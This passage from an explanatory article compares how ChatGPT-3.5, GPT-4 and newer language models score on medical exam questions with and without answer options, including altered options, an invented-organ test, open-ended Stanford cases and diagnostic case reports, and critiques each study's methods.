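| Right answer replaced by "none" | 88.3 | 52.8 | 78.4 | 12.6 |

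On the questions with statements, Qwen's score fell from 84% to 63%. Guessing explains little of this drop, since correcting for it would lower the original score only to 80%. Much of the remaining loss presumably comes from partial knowledge, which is often enough to pick the right combination from five but not to judge every statement correctly.

Such losses can turn a pass into a fail. Polish specialists need 60% to pass their written board exams, and Qwen scored between 67% and 74% on the original questions but between 39% and 43% on the altered ones. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024) reports that, on unaltered questions, GPT-3.5 passed none of the exams, while `gpt-4-0125-preview`, a GPT-4 Turbo model, passed 222.

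Replacing the right answer in the thyroid question would change "Graves' disease" to "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the diagnosis would no longer find it among the options, while one that had identified only an overactive thyroid would probably choose the goitre.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 American medical licensing questions. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them, and six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of those 68. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, both of which are trained to reason at length before answering. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost between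 26 and 37 points, although the paper's text and table differ on how much each model lost.

Bedi and colleagues set too strict a standard when they argued that a model that really reasons should score the same on both versions because the medicine has not changed. Many exam questions call for the best option on the list, and when that option is removed, the second best may still look acceptable. The 32 questions that dropped out suggest that this happens fairly often. The modified question is also harder because a model has to be confident enough to reject every other option. But DeepSeek-R1 still answered 57 of the 68 correctly, so most were answerable, and faulty questions alone can't explain Llama's 38-point drop.

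A bigger weakness is that "none" is always the right answer in these tests. A model that always chose it would score 100% without reading the question, and a model that avoided it for reasons unrelated to medicine would score close to zero. The Polish results show both tendencies. Llama's 12.6% is below the 20% expected from blind guessing, so the model must have favored the remaining distractors or avoided the "none" option. MediPhi, a small medical model, improved from 33% to 61% on the same Polish exam but fell from 63% to 20% on the English version. Lasik and colleagues attribute the improvement to an excessive preference for "none". A fairer test would include questions in which "none" is an option but is wrong.

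Somewhat newer models have the same problem. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B the same medical questions in seven versions. Some versions changed only the labels or the position of the right answer, one asked for all the wrong options, and one had no options. The models scored between 55% and 64% when the right answer was "None of the provided options", and between 81% and 91% on every other version. GPT-5-mini did best overall, but it answered only 58% of the questions correctly in all seven versions. The team ran GPT-5-mini and Gemini with little reasoning, and the results of Bedi and colleagues suggest that more would help.

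### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Altered questions still test real medicine, which a model's training data may cover. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tests how far a model can get without any knowledge of the subject, using questions about an invented organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded into a textbook of about 35,000 words. Together, the two models then wrote 488 four-option questions and translated them into French. The models that took the test never saw the textbooks.

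Blind guessing would give 25%. Two physicians who answered 100 of the English questions each scored 27%, while the 14 models averaged 64%. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 70% on the full questions and 46.5% when the researchers gave it only the options. Similarly, the three models that Cocchieri and colleagues tested on real exam questions typically scored between 40% and 50% from the options alone. A model might recognise the options in real questions from its training data, but that can't explain the results on the fictional Glianorex.

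A model can answer one of the questions by matching the treatment to the patient, without knowing what the invented organ, the Glianorex, does. The patient is a man with a disorder of the organ who works night shifts, drinks, eats badly and takes no exercise. The right option recommends a supplement, exercise, giving up alcohol, a more regular body clock and stress management. Two of the other three propose surgery or a transplant. DeepSeek-V3 took similar shortcuts in its written reasoning, favoring specific options over generic ones and assuming that an invented autoimmune disease would behave like a real one.

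The invented questions are probably easier to answer without knowing the subject than real ones. Language models wrote them and may have left patterns that other language models pick up. Professional exam writers edit out such cues. Also, if GPT-3.5 could answer 64% of real questions without knowing the subject, it should average at least that on licensing exams, but it averages 58%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 64% and GPT-4 Turbo about 68%, averaged over both languages and both sets of questions. On the English questions that GPT-4 Turbo had written, GPT-3.5 scored higher, 69% to 65%. GPT-4's overall lead of 4 points is small next to its 23-point lead on licensing exams, which suggests that most of that larger lead does not come from better test-taking. If the two models are about equally good at answering questions they know nothing about, then *s* is about the same for both, and the raw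 gap understates the difference in what they know. This holds only if their test-taking skills on an imaginary organ carry over to real medicine, where a better model has more partial knowledge to use.

Griot and colleagues drew a less favourable conclusion from the whole group of models, inferring that some of the progress on medical benchmarks may be progress in recognising patterns. Models that did better on American licensing questions also tended to do better on the English Glianorex questions, and differences in one score accounted for about 60% of the variation in the other. But a generally more capable model should do better on both tests anyway.

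### The case for multiple-choice exams

Exam boards still have good reasons to use multiple-choice questions. A machine can mark the answers instantly, and markers don't disagree about which option a candidate chose. Easy marking allows an exam to cover a whole curriculum. Sam and colleagues, by contrast, considered short written answers impractical for testing a representative sample of the curriculum in large groups, because machines could not easily mark them. The options also show candidates what kind of answer the examiner wants. When Mee and colleagues removed the options from 100 professionally written questions, a panel of physicians found 29 too ambiguous to mark fairly.

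The same experiment offers the best evidence that multiple-choice questions measure more than skill at choosing from lists. Over 12 months, students taking a national American exam in internal medicine each received four extra questions, two with options and two without. The versions were assigned at random, and no student saw the same question twice. On the 71 questions that the panel could mark, students averaged 80% with options and 65% without. In *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) pooled earlier research and also found lower scores without options, but only after they excluded one study with the opposite result, leaving two studies.

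Mee and colleagues concluded that the two formats measure very similar abilities on somewhat different scales. Students score lower without answer options, but if every student loses about 15 points, the same students still come out on top. The researchers correlated success on each question with students' results on the rest of the exam, which was entirely multiple-choice. The average correlation was 0.18 for questions with options and 0.19 for those without, so written answers predicted the exam result just as well as multiple-choice answers did. Correlations this low are normal for single questions. Mee and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which students' total scores in the two formats correlated highly.

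The advantage of objective marking applies fully to language models, but the argument that multiple-choice exams cover more material applies only in part. Students needed 83 seconds for a question with options and 105 seconds for one without, so a written exam of the same duration has to cover less. A model can answer thousands of questions of either kind, and only the marking limits how many can be used.

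The agreement between formats is much less certain to carry over to models, because it was found in people, who gain little from the options when they don't know the subject. The two physicians in the Glianorex test did no better than chance, while the models did far better. A change of format may therefore alter the rankings of models even if it preserves those of students. In the Polish study, Gemma-3-12B averaged 54% on the original questions and Llama3-8B 41%, but on altered versions of the same questions Gemma fell to 9% and Llama only to 19%. MedGemma-27B started almost 20 points ahead of the same Llama model and ended 5 points behind it. Leaving aside MediPhi, which tended to choose "none", no two models in that study changed places when their original scores differed by as much as the 23 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

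## The same questions with the answer options removed

The simplest way to find out how much answer options help a model is to ask the same questions without them. Kung and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first such tests, giving an early version of ChatGPT questions from the USMLE in three formats: without options, with options and a request for the answer only, and with options and a request for both an answer and an explanation.

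### Tests of the two original versions

Flores-Cohaila, García-Vicente and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on the Peruvian National Licensing Medical Examination*, used the same three formats for all 180 questions of Peru's 2022 exam, in the original Spanish. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so they could not have included this exam. When a reply was unclear, the researchers asked again, up to three times. They tested GPT-3.5 in March 2023 and GPT-4 in May. These are GPT-3.5's results:

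| Format | Correct answers out of 180 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Options, with an explanation | 139 | 77.2 |
| Options, answer only | 133 | 73.9 |
| No options | 109 | 60.6 |

Scores without the options were 13 points lower than in the answer-only format and 17 points lower than in the format with an explanation. The 17-point gap is probably the fairer comparison, because the open-ended prompt also let the model reason in writing. GPT-3.5 would still have passed the exam without the options, with 109 correct answers against a pass mark of 95. The 1,025 people who had answered the same questions with options averaged 99.

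GPT-4 answered 155 questions correctly, or 86.1%. The paper doesn't specify the format but compares this score with GPT-3.5's 139, so GPT-4 presumably had the options and gave an explanation. That makes the gap between the versions 9 points, much smaller than the 23 in the meta-analysis. The methods describe all three formats for both versions, but the results give only this one score for GPT-4, so readers can't calculate the gap for questions without options.

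Liu and colleagues found only four studies of licensing exams that compared ChatGPT's performance on open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two just described found significantly worse results on open-ended questions. Of the other two, one found slightly better results, and one used just ten short questions, with every answer earning an "A". The review's abstract says ChatGPT did significantly worse on open-ended questions, which is a strong claim given that only two of the four studies found this.

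The small-talk experiment by Safrai and colleagues tested both versions in both formats. Without small talk, ChatGPT-3.5's scores in the two formats differed by 11 points. Adding small talk widened ChatGPT-4's lead by 3 points with answer options and by 17 points without them. Perhaps the options helped ChatGPT-3.5 identify the relevant details, since a list of thyroid disorders makes it clear that a bicycle ride is irrelevant. This is one small experiment with an artificial distraction, but it suggests that answer options can hide a weakness of the older version.

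### GPT-4 on the British licensing exam

Two papers report tests of GPT-4 on practice questions for the United Kingdom's new Medical Licensing Assessment. The questions came from two freely available practice exams, each with 100 five-option questions. The researchers left out nine questions with images and asked the other 191 both with and without the options. Casals-Farre, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) describe the first round of tests, from June 2023, in *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) add a second round, from December 2024, in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*.

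| GPT-4 tested in | With options (%) | Without options (%) | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 88.0 | 68.1 | 19.9 |
| December 2024 | 93.7 | 81.7 | 12.0 |
| Improvement (points) | 5.8 | 13.6 | |

In June 2023, GPT-4 answered 38 fewer questions correctly without the answer options than with them. Casals-Farre and colleagues report that it got eight questions right only without the options, so it must have got 46 right only with them. They suggest that plausible wrong options misled the model on those eight.

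Neither paper tested GPT-3.5, but the two rounds allow a similar comparison between an older and a newer "GPT-4". The newer one gave 48% fewer wrong answers with options (12, down from 23) and 43% fewer without (35, down from 61), so by this measure it improved about equally in both formats. In absolute terms, its lead is more than twice as large without options, but there was also more room to improve in that format. The paper's p-value of 1.00 for the open-ended improvement cannot be right.

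It is unclear what changed between the rounds. The researchers chose "GPT-4" on the website both times, but OpenAI may have been running a different model under that name by December 2024. The researchers also left web browsing on, and the practice papers had been online for at least 18 months, so the later model may have looked up some answers or seen them in training.

The size of the format gap depended heavily on what the question asked for:

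| Competency | Questions | June 2023: with, without options (%) | Format gap (points) | December 2024: with, without options (%) | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 57 | 91.2, 84.2 | 7.0 | 96.5, 91.2 | 5.3 |
| Core medical knowledge | 32 | 87.5, 71.9 | 15.6 | 90.6, 84.4 | 6.3 |
| Pharmacology and prescribing | 32 | 81.3, 62.5 | 18.8 | 93.8, 81.3 | 12.5 |
| Investigation | 27 | 92.6, 63.0 | 29.6 | 100.0, 70.4 | 29.6 |
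| Management | 43 | 86.0, 51.2 | 34.9 | 88.4, 74.4 | 14.0 |

GPT-4 could usually name a disease without answer options, but it had much more trouble naming the test or treatment the examiners wanted. In June 2023, removing the options lowered its accuracy five times as much on management questions as on diagnosis questions. The groups of questions are small, so a difference of a few points between two groups means little, but a difference of 28 points is hard to attribute to chance.

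Removing the options also lowered scores more on questions that required several steps of reasoning, such as making a diagnosis and then choosing a treatment. With options, a model that makes an error partway through can still select a sensible treatment from the list. In the first round, scores were 26 points lower without options on the 61 multi-step questions and 17 points lower on the 130 single-step ones. The drops were smaller in the second round, at 15 and 11 points.

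### Whether weaker models lose more

If weaker models depend more on the options, multiple-choice exams make them look closer to stronger ones than they are. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) is the largest recent test of this. Its main comparison covers twelve models and 2,576 four-option questions from MedQA (American licensing questions, also used by Vals AI), MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) and MedBullets (a bank of American practice cases). When the options were removed, another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the answers matched the key.

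Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least 23 points, and the worst affected lost 40. Nananukul and Kejriwal had chosen a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger model led by 10.1 points on average with options and by 13.4 points without, and its lead grew in all six pairs:

| Developer | Smaller and larger model | Lead with options (points) | Lead without options (points) |
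|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash, V4 Pro | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen | 3.5 9B, 3.7 Plus | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Mistral | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large 3 | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Google | MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B | 7.3 | 9.7 |

Removing the chance to guess among options could by itself produce a change of this size. The standard correction for guessing turns a lead of 10.1 points with four options into one of 13.5 points, almost exactly the lead without options. The close match may be partly luck, because the same correction lowers average accuracy only from 82.3% to 76.4%. Lucky guesses can therefore explain about 6 of the 31 points by which average accuracy fell without options. The rest must have other causes, such as no longer being able to eliminate wrong options or recognize the right answer,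 or the questions themselves.

Nananukul and Kejriwal report in their supplement that removing the options widens the gap in percentage points but not in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Llama 4 Maverick's odds were 3.2 times those of Llama 3.1 8B with options and 2.7 times without them, although its lead in points grew. Percentage points can understate the difference between two models when one is close to 100%, because its score has little room to rise. Points are the right measure of how many more questions the better model will answer correctly, but a gap that widens only in points is weak evidence that weaker models rely more on the options.

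The two tests may also have differed in more than the options. Counting prompt and reply together, MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question in the multiple-choice test and about 180 in the open-ended one. Four short options use few tokens, so the model must have either received much longer prompts or written much more reasoning in the multiple-choice test. MedGemma 27B, MedGemma 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B had the largest differences in tokens and also the largest drops, of 37 to 40 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options, since both MedGemma models specialise in medicine, but Qwen 3.5 9B is a general-purpose model and its score dropped almost as much.

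Removing the answer options changed the ranking of some models. MedGemma 27B led GPT-OSS 20B by 8.7 points with the options and trailed it by 1.4 points without them. This was the largest multiple-choice lead that reversed. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 is much larger, at 23 points, so it would be surprising if removing the options reversed their order.

Other recent tests give mixed results on whether removing the options widens the gap between stronger and weaker models. Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla (2024), in *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval*, turned 1,272 of the MedQA questions into an open-ended set called OpenMedQA. Seven models scored between 7 and 30 points lower without the options than with them. Llama 3.1's 70B version led the 8B version by 16 points with options and by 27 without, and the gap also grew when measured in odds. The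 larger Qwen2.5 model's lead over the smaller one grew from 16 to 22 points. But between the two sizes of Aloe, a medical model, the gap shrank from 15 to 12 points. The smaller Aloe lost only 12 points without options, while the general-purpose Llama of the same size lost 30. Medical training seems to have made this model less dependent on the options, the opposite of what Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop, but it also graded the answers and may have favoured its own.

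In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the facts of 1,035 cases over several turns of conversation, then asked for a diagnosis. The models averaged 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without. On the 600 cases from MedQA, GPT-5-mini's lead over GPT-OSS-20B grew from 9 to 17 points when the options were removed. The 27B MedGemma model led the 4B one by 20 points in both formats. In Med42, another family of medical models, the larger model's lead shrank from 12 to 8 points without the options.

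FreeMedQA, a set of open-ended questions paired with multiple-choice versions, is one of the few newer benchmarks used to test GPT-3.5. The final paper is Singh, Alyakin and Alber (2025), *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*. The preprint, *It is Too Many Options* (2025), reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B scored an average of 39 points lower without answer options. This average does not show whether GPT-3.5's score fell more than the other two models' scores.

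These tests suggest that ChatGPT-4's lead in points would probably grow if the answer options were removed, though this is far from certain. The lead grew in most of the pairs of models above, and removing the chance to guess would by itself tend to widen it. But exceptions are too common for anyone to calculate the open-ended lead from the multiple-choice one.

### Questions that need their options

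Removing the options can lower a model's score even when its answers are medically sound. Suppose an exam asks for the best initial treatment of the woman with Graves' disease, and the correct option is propranolol, which slows the heart and eases the tremor. Propranolol is the best choice if none of the other options treats an overactive thyroid. Without the options, a model might answer carbimazole, which reduces thyroid hormone production. That answer would be reasonable, since many patients start carbimazole at the same visit, but it would not match the answer key.

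Some questions only make sense with their options. One of the MedMCQA questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal used asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. Without the options, any true statement about the tooth answers the question, but only one matches the answer key.

Questions that are ambiguous without their options may be common, since the physicians in Mee and colleagues' experiment rejected 29 out of 100 for this reason. If the same share of Nananukul and Kejriwal's questions were ambiguous, and the models lost every mark they had earned on them with options, average accuracy would fall by about 24 points, or three-quarters of the actual drop. This is an upper limit for that share of questions, because a model will sometimes give the expected answer to an ambiguous question, but it is too large to assume that the whole drop reflects missing knowledge.

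The studies dealt with this problem in different ways, and most did little about it:

| Study | How it produced the open-ended questions | Questions it left out | Average loss without options (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flores-Cohaila and colleagues | Removed the options | None | 17 (GPT-3.5) |
| Casals-Farre and colleagues; Baskaran and colleagues | Removed the options | Nine with images | 20, later 12 (GPT-4) |
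| Nananukul and Kejriwal | Removed the options | A fourth set with only yes, no or maybe answers | 31 |
| Bayarri-Planas and colleagues | Had DeepSeek-R1 rephrase each question | One that needed an image | 17 |
| Fang and colleagues | Asked for a diagnosis at the end of the case | Everything except diagnosis | 20 |

Rewording a question can fix a lead-in such as "Which of the following", but it cannot restore information that appeared only in the options. If several treatments are reasonable, the question still has several acceptable answers after rewording. Using only diagnosis questions works better, because a patient in an exam question usually has one disease with one accepted name.

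The British results by competency fit the objection well. GPT-4's score fell little on diagnosis and most on management and investigation, where several answers can be defensible. The expected answers also follow British guidelines, which may differ from those of other countries. A model can often infer from the options which guideline the examiners had in mind.

Two findings suggest that the questions only partly explain the lower scores without options. First, the models tested by Fang and colleagues lost 20 points even though all the cases asked for a diagnosis. GPT-5-mini, the strongest of them, fell from 94% to 75% on the MedQA cases. Second, GPT-4 answered ten more of the 43 British management questions correctly without options in December 2024 than in June 2023, but only one more with options. A better model should not do much better on questions that have no single answer. Unless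 the later model found or remembered the official answers, many of the earlier errors were due to the model's limitations. The students in Mee and colleagues' study also lost marks without options, even on the questions that the physicians considered fair.

In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) used a language model to screen each question from four benchmarks and rewrite those that could work without options. Removing the options lowered scores much less than in the unscreened tests. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 55% to 47% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 59% to 49%, while seven of the 15 existing models scored more than 3 points higher without options.

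The screening may have removed harder questions along with the ambiguous ones, so the two scores do not come from exactly the same set. Some of the multiple-choice scores are also implausibly low. Qwen2.5 7B scored 13% with options and 43% without, probably more because it failed to give its choice in the required form than because it lacked medical knowledge.

The same team also asked the models for a ranked list of possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's list included the expected answer for 68% of the questions, while its single answer was right for only 49%. So on at least 19% of the questions, the model could produce the expected answer but gave a different one when allowed only one. A list gives a model more chances to be right, but Gemini's lists averaged only 3.4 items.

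Letting models list several answers also changed the comparison between stronger and weaker models. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weakest of the three Gemini models tested, by 10 points. When each could give only one written answer, Pro scored 49.2% and Flash Lite 48.7%. When they could list several answers, Pro led by 15 points. An open-ended test that accepts only one answer can therefore hide a stronger model's advantage, although it can also reveal one.

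## How the two versions did on questions written as free response

Few researchers gave both versions of ChatGPT tests that were open-ended from the start, and those who did used small sets of questions.

### Fourteen cases from a Stanford exam

*Chatbot vs Medical Student Performance on Free-Response Clinical Reasoning Examinations* (Strong, DiGiammarino and colleagues, 2023) used 14 cases from Stanford's final exams in clinical reasoning, which first- and second-year medical and physician assistant students took between 2019 and 2022. Each case was about 600 to 1,100 words long and revealed the patient's story in stages, with two to seven questions along the way.

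The cases also contained many irrelevant details, such as unrelated chronic conditions and medications, according to *ChatGPT Out-scores Medical Students on Complex Clinical Care Exam Questions* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. These details may have lowered only ChatGPT-3.5's scores, as irrelevant sentences did for written answers in the small-talk experiment by Safrai and colleagues.

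Between January and April 2023, the team ran each case through each version twice. Two faculty members independently graded the replies with the original exam rubrics. The team averaged their scores and compared them with the students' old exam results.

Before the test, the researchers ran the cases through the chatbot and reworded some questions until it gave relevant replies. It had misunderstood terms that the students knew from their course, such as "problem list" (a list of the patient's past and present medical issues) and "illness script" (a summary of a disease's typical features). Explaining the terms improved its answers. The scores therefore measure how ChatGPT did on questions adapted to it, while the students answered the originals. The team had already tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 14 such cases in an earlier study, so they probably did much of the rewording with that version. If so,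 the changes favoured ChatGPT-3.5, and the real gap between the versions may be slightly larger than reported.

ChatGPT-4 scored 18 points higher than ChatGPT-3.5 (95% confidence interval 12 to 23) and 4.2 points higher than the students (0.7 to 7.8). These are the scores for eight of the cases:

| Case | ChatGPT-3.5 (%) | ChatGPT-4 (%) | Students (%) | Version gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
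| Acute lightheadedness | 41.5 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 28.8 |
| Chronic shortness of breath | 60.4 | 85.7 | 74.1 | 25.3 |
| Acute confusion and high blood pressure | 65.4 | 88.7 | 78.2 | 23.3 |
| Acute abdominal pain and fever | 79.4 | 99.4 | 86.8 | 20.0 |
| Chronic fatigue and anaemia | 62.9 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 13.9 |
| Acute chest pain | 82.3 | 91.7 | 96.0 | 9.4 |
| Acute abdominal pain and nausea | 81.1 | 86.5 | 84.1 | 5.4 |
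| Chronic diarrhoea and missed periods | 65 | 70.2 | 82.1 | 5 |
| **Average of all 14 cases** | 68.9 | 86.4 | 81.9 | 17.6 |

ChatGPT-4 beat ChatGPT-3.5 on all 14 cases and the student average on 11. ChatGPT-3.5 beat the students on only one, by 0.4 points.

The paper breaks down the scores by skill for ChatGPT-4 and the students, but not for ChatGPT-3.5. ChatGPT-4's only clear advantage was in writing problem lists, where it scored 88% and the students 72%. "Problem list" was one of the terms the researchers had to explain to the chatbot, which may account for part of its lead. The other differences were 5 points or less. ChatGPT-4 was slightly ahead on illness scripts (92% to 88%), on diagnostic schemas, which sort the causes of a symptom into categories (90% to 85%), and on a mixed group of other skills, such as choosing tests (86% to 83%). The students were slightly ahead on listing possible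 diagnoses (86% to 84%), and both scored 82% on summarising the case.

ChatGPT-4 also made up fewer facts about the patients, according to a Stanford HAI article. One such error is giving a patient a fever that the case does not mention. The article gives no count of these errors. A multiple-choice exam that records only a letter could not have revealed them.

### How an 18-point gap became a 50-point gap

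The gap between the two versions looks nearly three times as large in the pass rates. With a pass mark of 70%, ChatGPT-3.5 passed 43% of its attempts and ChatGPT-4 passed 93%, while the students' pass rate was 85%. Each version ran the 14 cases twice, so ChatGPT-3.5 passed 12 of its 28 attempts and ChatGPT-4 passed 26.

ChatGPT-3.5 averaged about 69%, just below the pass mark, as it did on many licensing exams. Six of its 14 case averages were between 60% and 68%, so a moderate improvement could turn nearly all of its failures into passes. If each case average had been 18 points higher, the number above the pass mark would have risen from seven (50%) to 13 (93%), and only the lightheadedness case would still have failed.

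A pass rate is the probability that a score *Z* is above a threshold *τ*:

*A* = P(*Z* > *τ*)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, uses this formula to explain how a gradual improvement in *Z* can produce a sudden jump in *A*. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that such scoring produces many of the abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models.

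The Stanford case averages show how much depends on where the pass mark is:

| Pass mark (%) | Cases ChatGPT-3.5 would pass | Cases ChatGPT-4 would pass | Gap in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 7 |
| 70 | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 50 |
| 80 | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 57 |
| 90 | 0 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 43 |

If the pass mark had been 60%, the two versions would have looked almost equally good. Strong called ChatGPT-3.5 "borderline passing", which fits its average score of 69% better than its pass rate of 43%.

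ChatGPT-4 averaged above 70% on every case but failed two of its 28 runs. Its averages on two cases were only 70.2% and 70.3%, so it probably failed one of the two runs on each.

To measure how much scores vary between runs, Strong and colleagues ran one complex case 20 times through each version. ChatGPT-4 passed every time and ChatGPT-3.5 passed seven times (35%). In the team's earlier preprint, which covers only ChatGPT-3.5, scores on the repeated case ranged from 56% to 81%. This 25-point range is larger than the average gap between the two versions.

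A single run could therefore have produced a clear failure or a comfortable pass. Two runs are not much better, because if ChatGPT-3.5 has a 35% chance of passing each time, it will pass once and fail once about 46% of the time (2 × 0.35 × 0.65). The 18-point gap is more reliable because it is based on averages over 28 runs of each version, but the scores for individual cases could easily be several points off. ChatGPT-4's scores on the repeated case varied less.

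### Doctors' questions and the top of the scale

The Stanford cases were exam material. For *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions*, Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues (2023) instead asked physicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to write questions from their own specialties and grade the replies. According to the abstract, 33 physicians wrote all 284 questions, but according to the methods, they contributed 180. Two senior authors wrote and graded the other 104, of which 44 were about melanoma and cancer immunotherapy and 60 about common conditions.

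The physicians chose questions that had clear answers in medical guidelines. One asked for the first-line treatment of an early stage of mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin. Nearly half of the 180 questions needed only a binary answer, such as yes or no. These count as open-ended because the model sees no list of options, but random guessing would get about half of them right.

Graders rated accuracy from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct), with 5 meaning nearly all correct. They rated completeness from 1 to 3. ChatGPT-3.5's mean accuracy on the 284 questions was 4.8 and its median was 5.5.

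ChatGPT-4 answered only the 44 questions on melanoma and immunotherapy, 90 days after ChatGPT-3.5 had answered them. Its mean accuracy was 5.7, compared with 5.2 for ChatGPT-3.5, and the median was 6 for both. Some of the improvement might have occurred without the new version, since ChatGPT-3.5's worst answers to other questions had also improved when the team repeated those questions.

The median was already at the top of the scale, so it could not rise even if the replies improved. This is called a ceiling effect. Suppose a doctor asks how to treat a woman with Graves' disease who hopes to become pregnant. One version correctly recommends tablets, and the other also explains which tablet is safer in early pregnancy. Both replies can get a 6 for accuracy, although the second is more useful.

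A median is especially insensitive when more than half the scores are at the maximum. If six out of ten replies score 6 and four score 2, the mean is 4.4 and the median is 6. Raising the four bad replies from 2 to 5 increases the mean to 5.6 but leaves the median at 6, even though the model no longer makes serious mistakes.

Goodman and colleagues report that 31 of the original answers scored below the maximum of 6. With ChatGPT-4, 24 of these improved, one stayed the same and six got worse. The 31 are presumably individual scores from the two graders, out of 88 in total, because the median could not have been 6 if 31 of the 44 answers had scored below it. In that case, about 65% of the original scores were already at the maximum.

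The choice of questions limited how much ChatGPT-4 could improve on ChatGPT-3.5. ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 5.2 out of 6 on the 44 questions, so ChatGPT-4 could gain at most 0.8 points, and it gained 0.5. On the 180 questions from the 33 physicians, ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 4.4, which left room for a gain of 1.6 points. If ChatGPT-4 had gained the same share of the available points there, its lead would have been about 1 point, twice the reported one.

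*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) later made a similar comparison between GPT-4 and a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, released in September 2024. On six diagnostic cases, o1-preview's median score was 97% and GPT-4's was 92%. On five cases about managing patients, the medians were 86% and 42%. The estimated lead for o1-preview was about 4 points on the diagnostic cases and 42 on the management cases.

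On the diagnostic cases, even a perfect model could have beaten GPT-4's median by only 8 points. This ceiling may not fully explain the difference between the tests, since they measure different skills and o1-preview may have improved more in management than in diagnosis. Both estimates are also imprecise because there were so few cases. In another test, physicians graded written reasoning on a 10-point scale, and o1-preview got full marks for 78 of 80 replies, compared with 47 for GPT-4. A model better than o1-preview could score almost no higher on that test.

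### Diagnoses from published case reports

Case reports, in which doctors describe unusual patients in medical journals, provide another kind of open-ended test. The model generates possible diagnoses from the patient's history, and graders compare them with the final diagnosis in the report.

One team first gave both versions 109 multiple-choice practice questions for USMLE Step 2. ChatGPT-3.5 answered 52 correctly (47.7%) and ChatGPT-4 answered 95 (87.2%). This 39-point gap is larger than any exam gap described so far. Because ChatGPT-4 did so much better, the team used only that version for the second part of the test, 63 published case reports on diseases from the same questions.

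The researchers left out test results that would have revealed the diagnosis, then asked ChatGPT-4 for the three most likely diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among them in 47 cases (74.6%). On the 63 exam questions about the same diseases, ChatGPT-4 had chosen the right option 54 times (85.7%).

The two tests share only their diseases, so this 11-point difference doesn't measure the effect of question format. Case reports tend to describe rare or misleading illnesses, which makes them harder than exam questions. But ChatGPT-4 had three attempts at the diagnosis for each case report and could choose only one option for each exam question. Its first suggestion was correct in 33 of the 63 cases (52.4%), so the difference would have been 33 points if only the first had counted.

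Many of the errors involved diseases that were rare or resembled other conditions. In one case, an infant with several birth defects had breathing problems. ChatGPT-4 suggested pneumonia, bronchiectasis and tuberculosis, which might explain the breathing problems but not the underlying syndrome.

The study can't show whether ChatGPT-4 was better at diagnosing the case reports, because ChatGPT-3.5 wasn't given them. Hirosawa, Kawamura and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes*. They took 52 case reports from the general medicine department of a Japanese university hospital and asked each version for the ten most likely illnesses. Three physicians from other hospitals divided the cases among themselves and wrote their own lists. Two more physicians checked whether each list contained the final diagnosis,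 or one close enough to lead to prompt and appropriate treatment.

| Where the correct diagnosis had to appear | ChatGPT-3.5 (%) | ChatGPT-4 (%) | Physicians (%) | Version gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 42.3 | 59.6 | 50.0 | 17.3 |
| In the first five | 65.4 | 80.8 | 67.3 | 15.4 |
| Anywhere in the ten | 73.1 | 82.7 | 75.0 | 9.6 |

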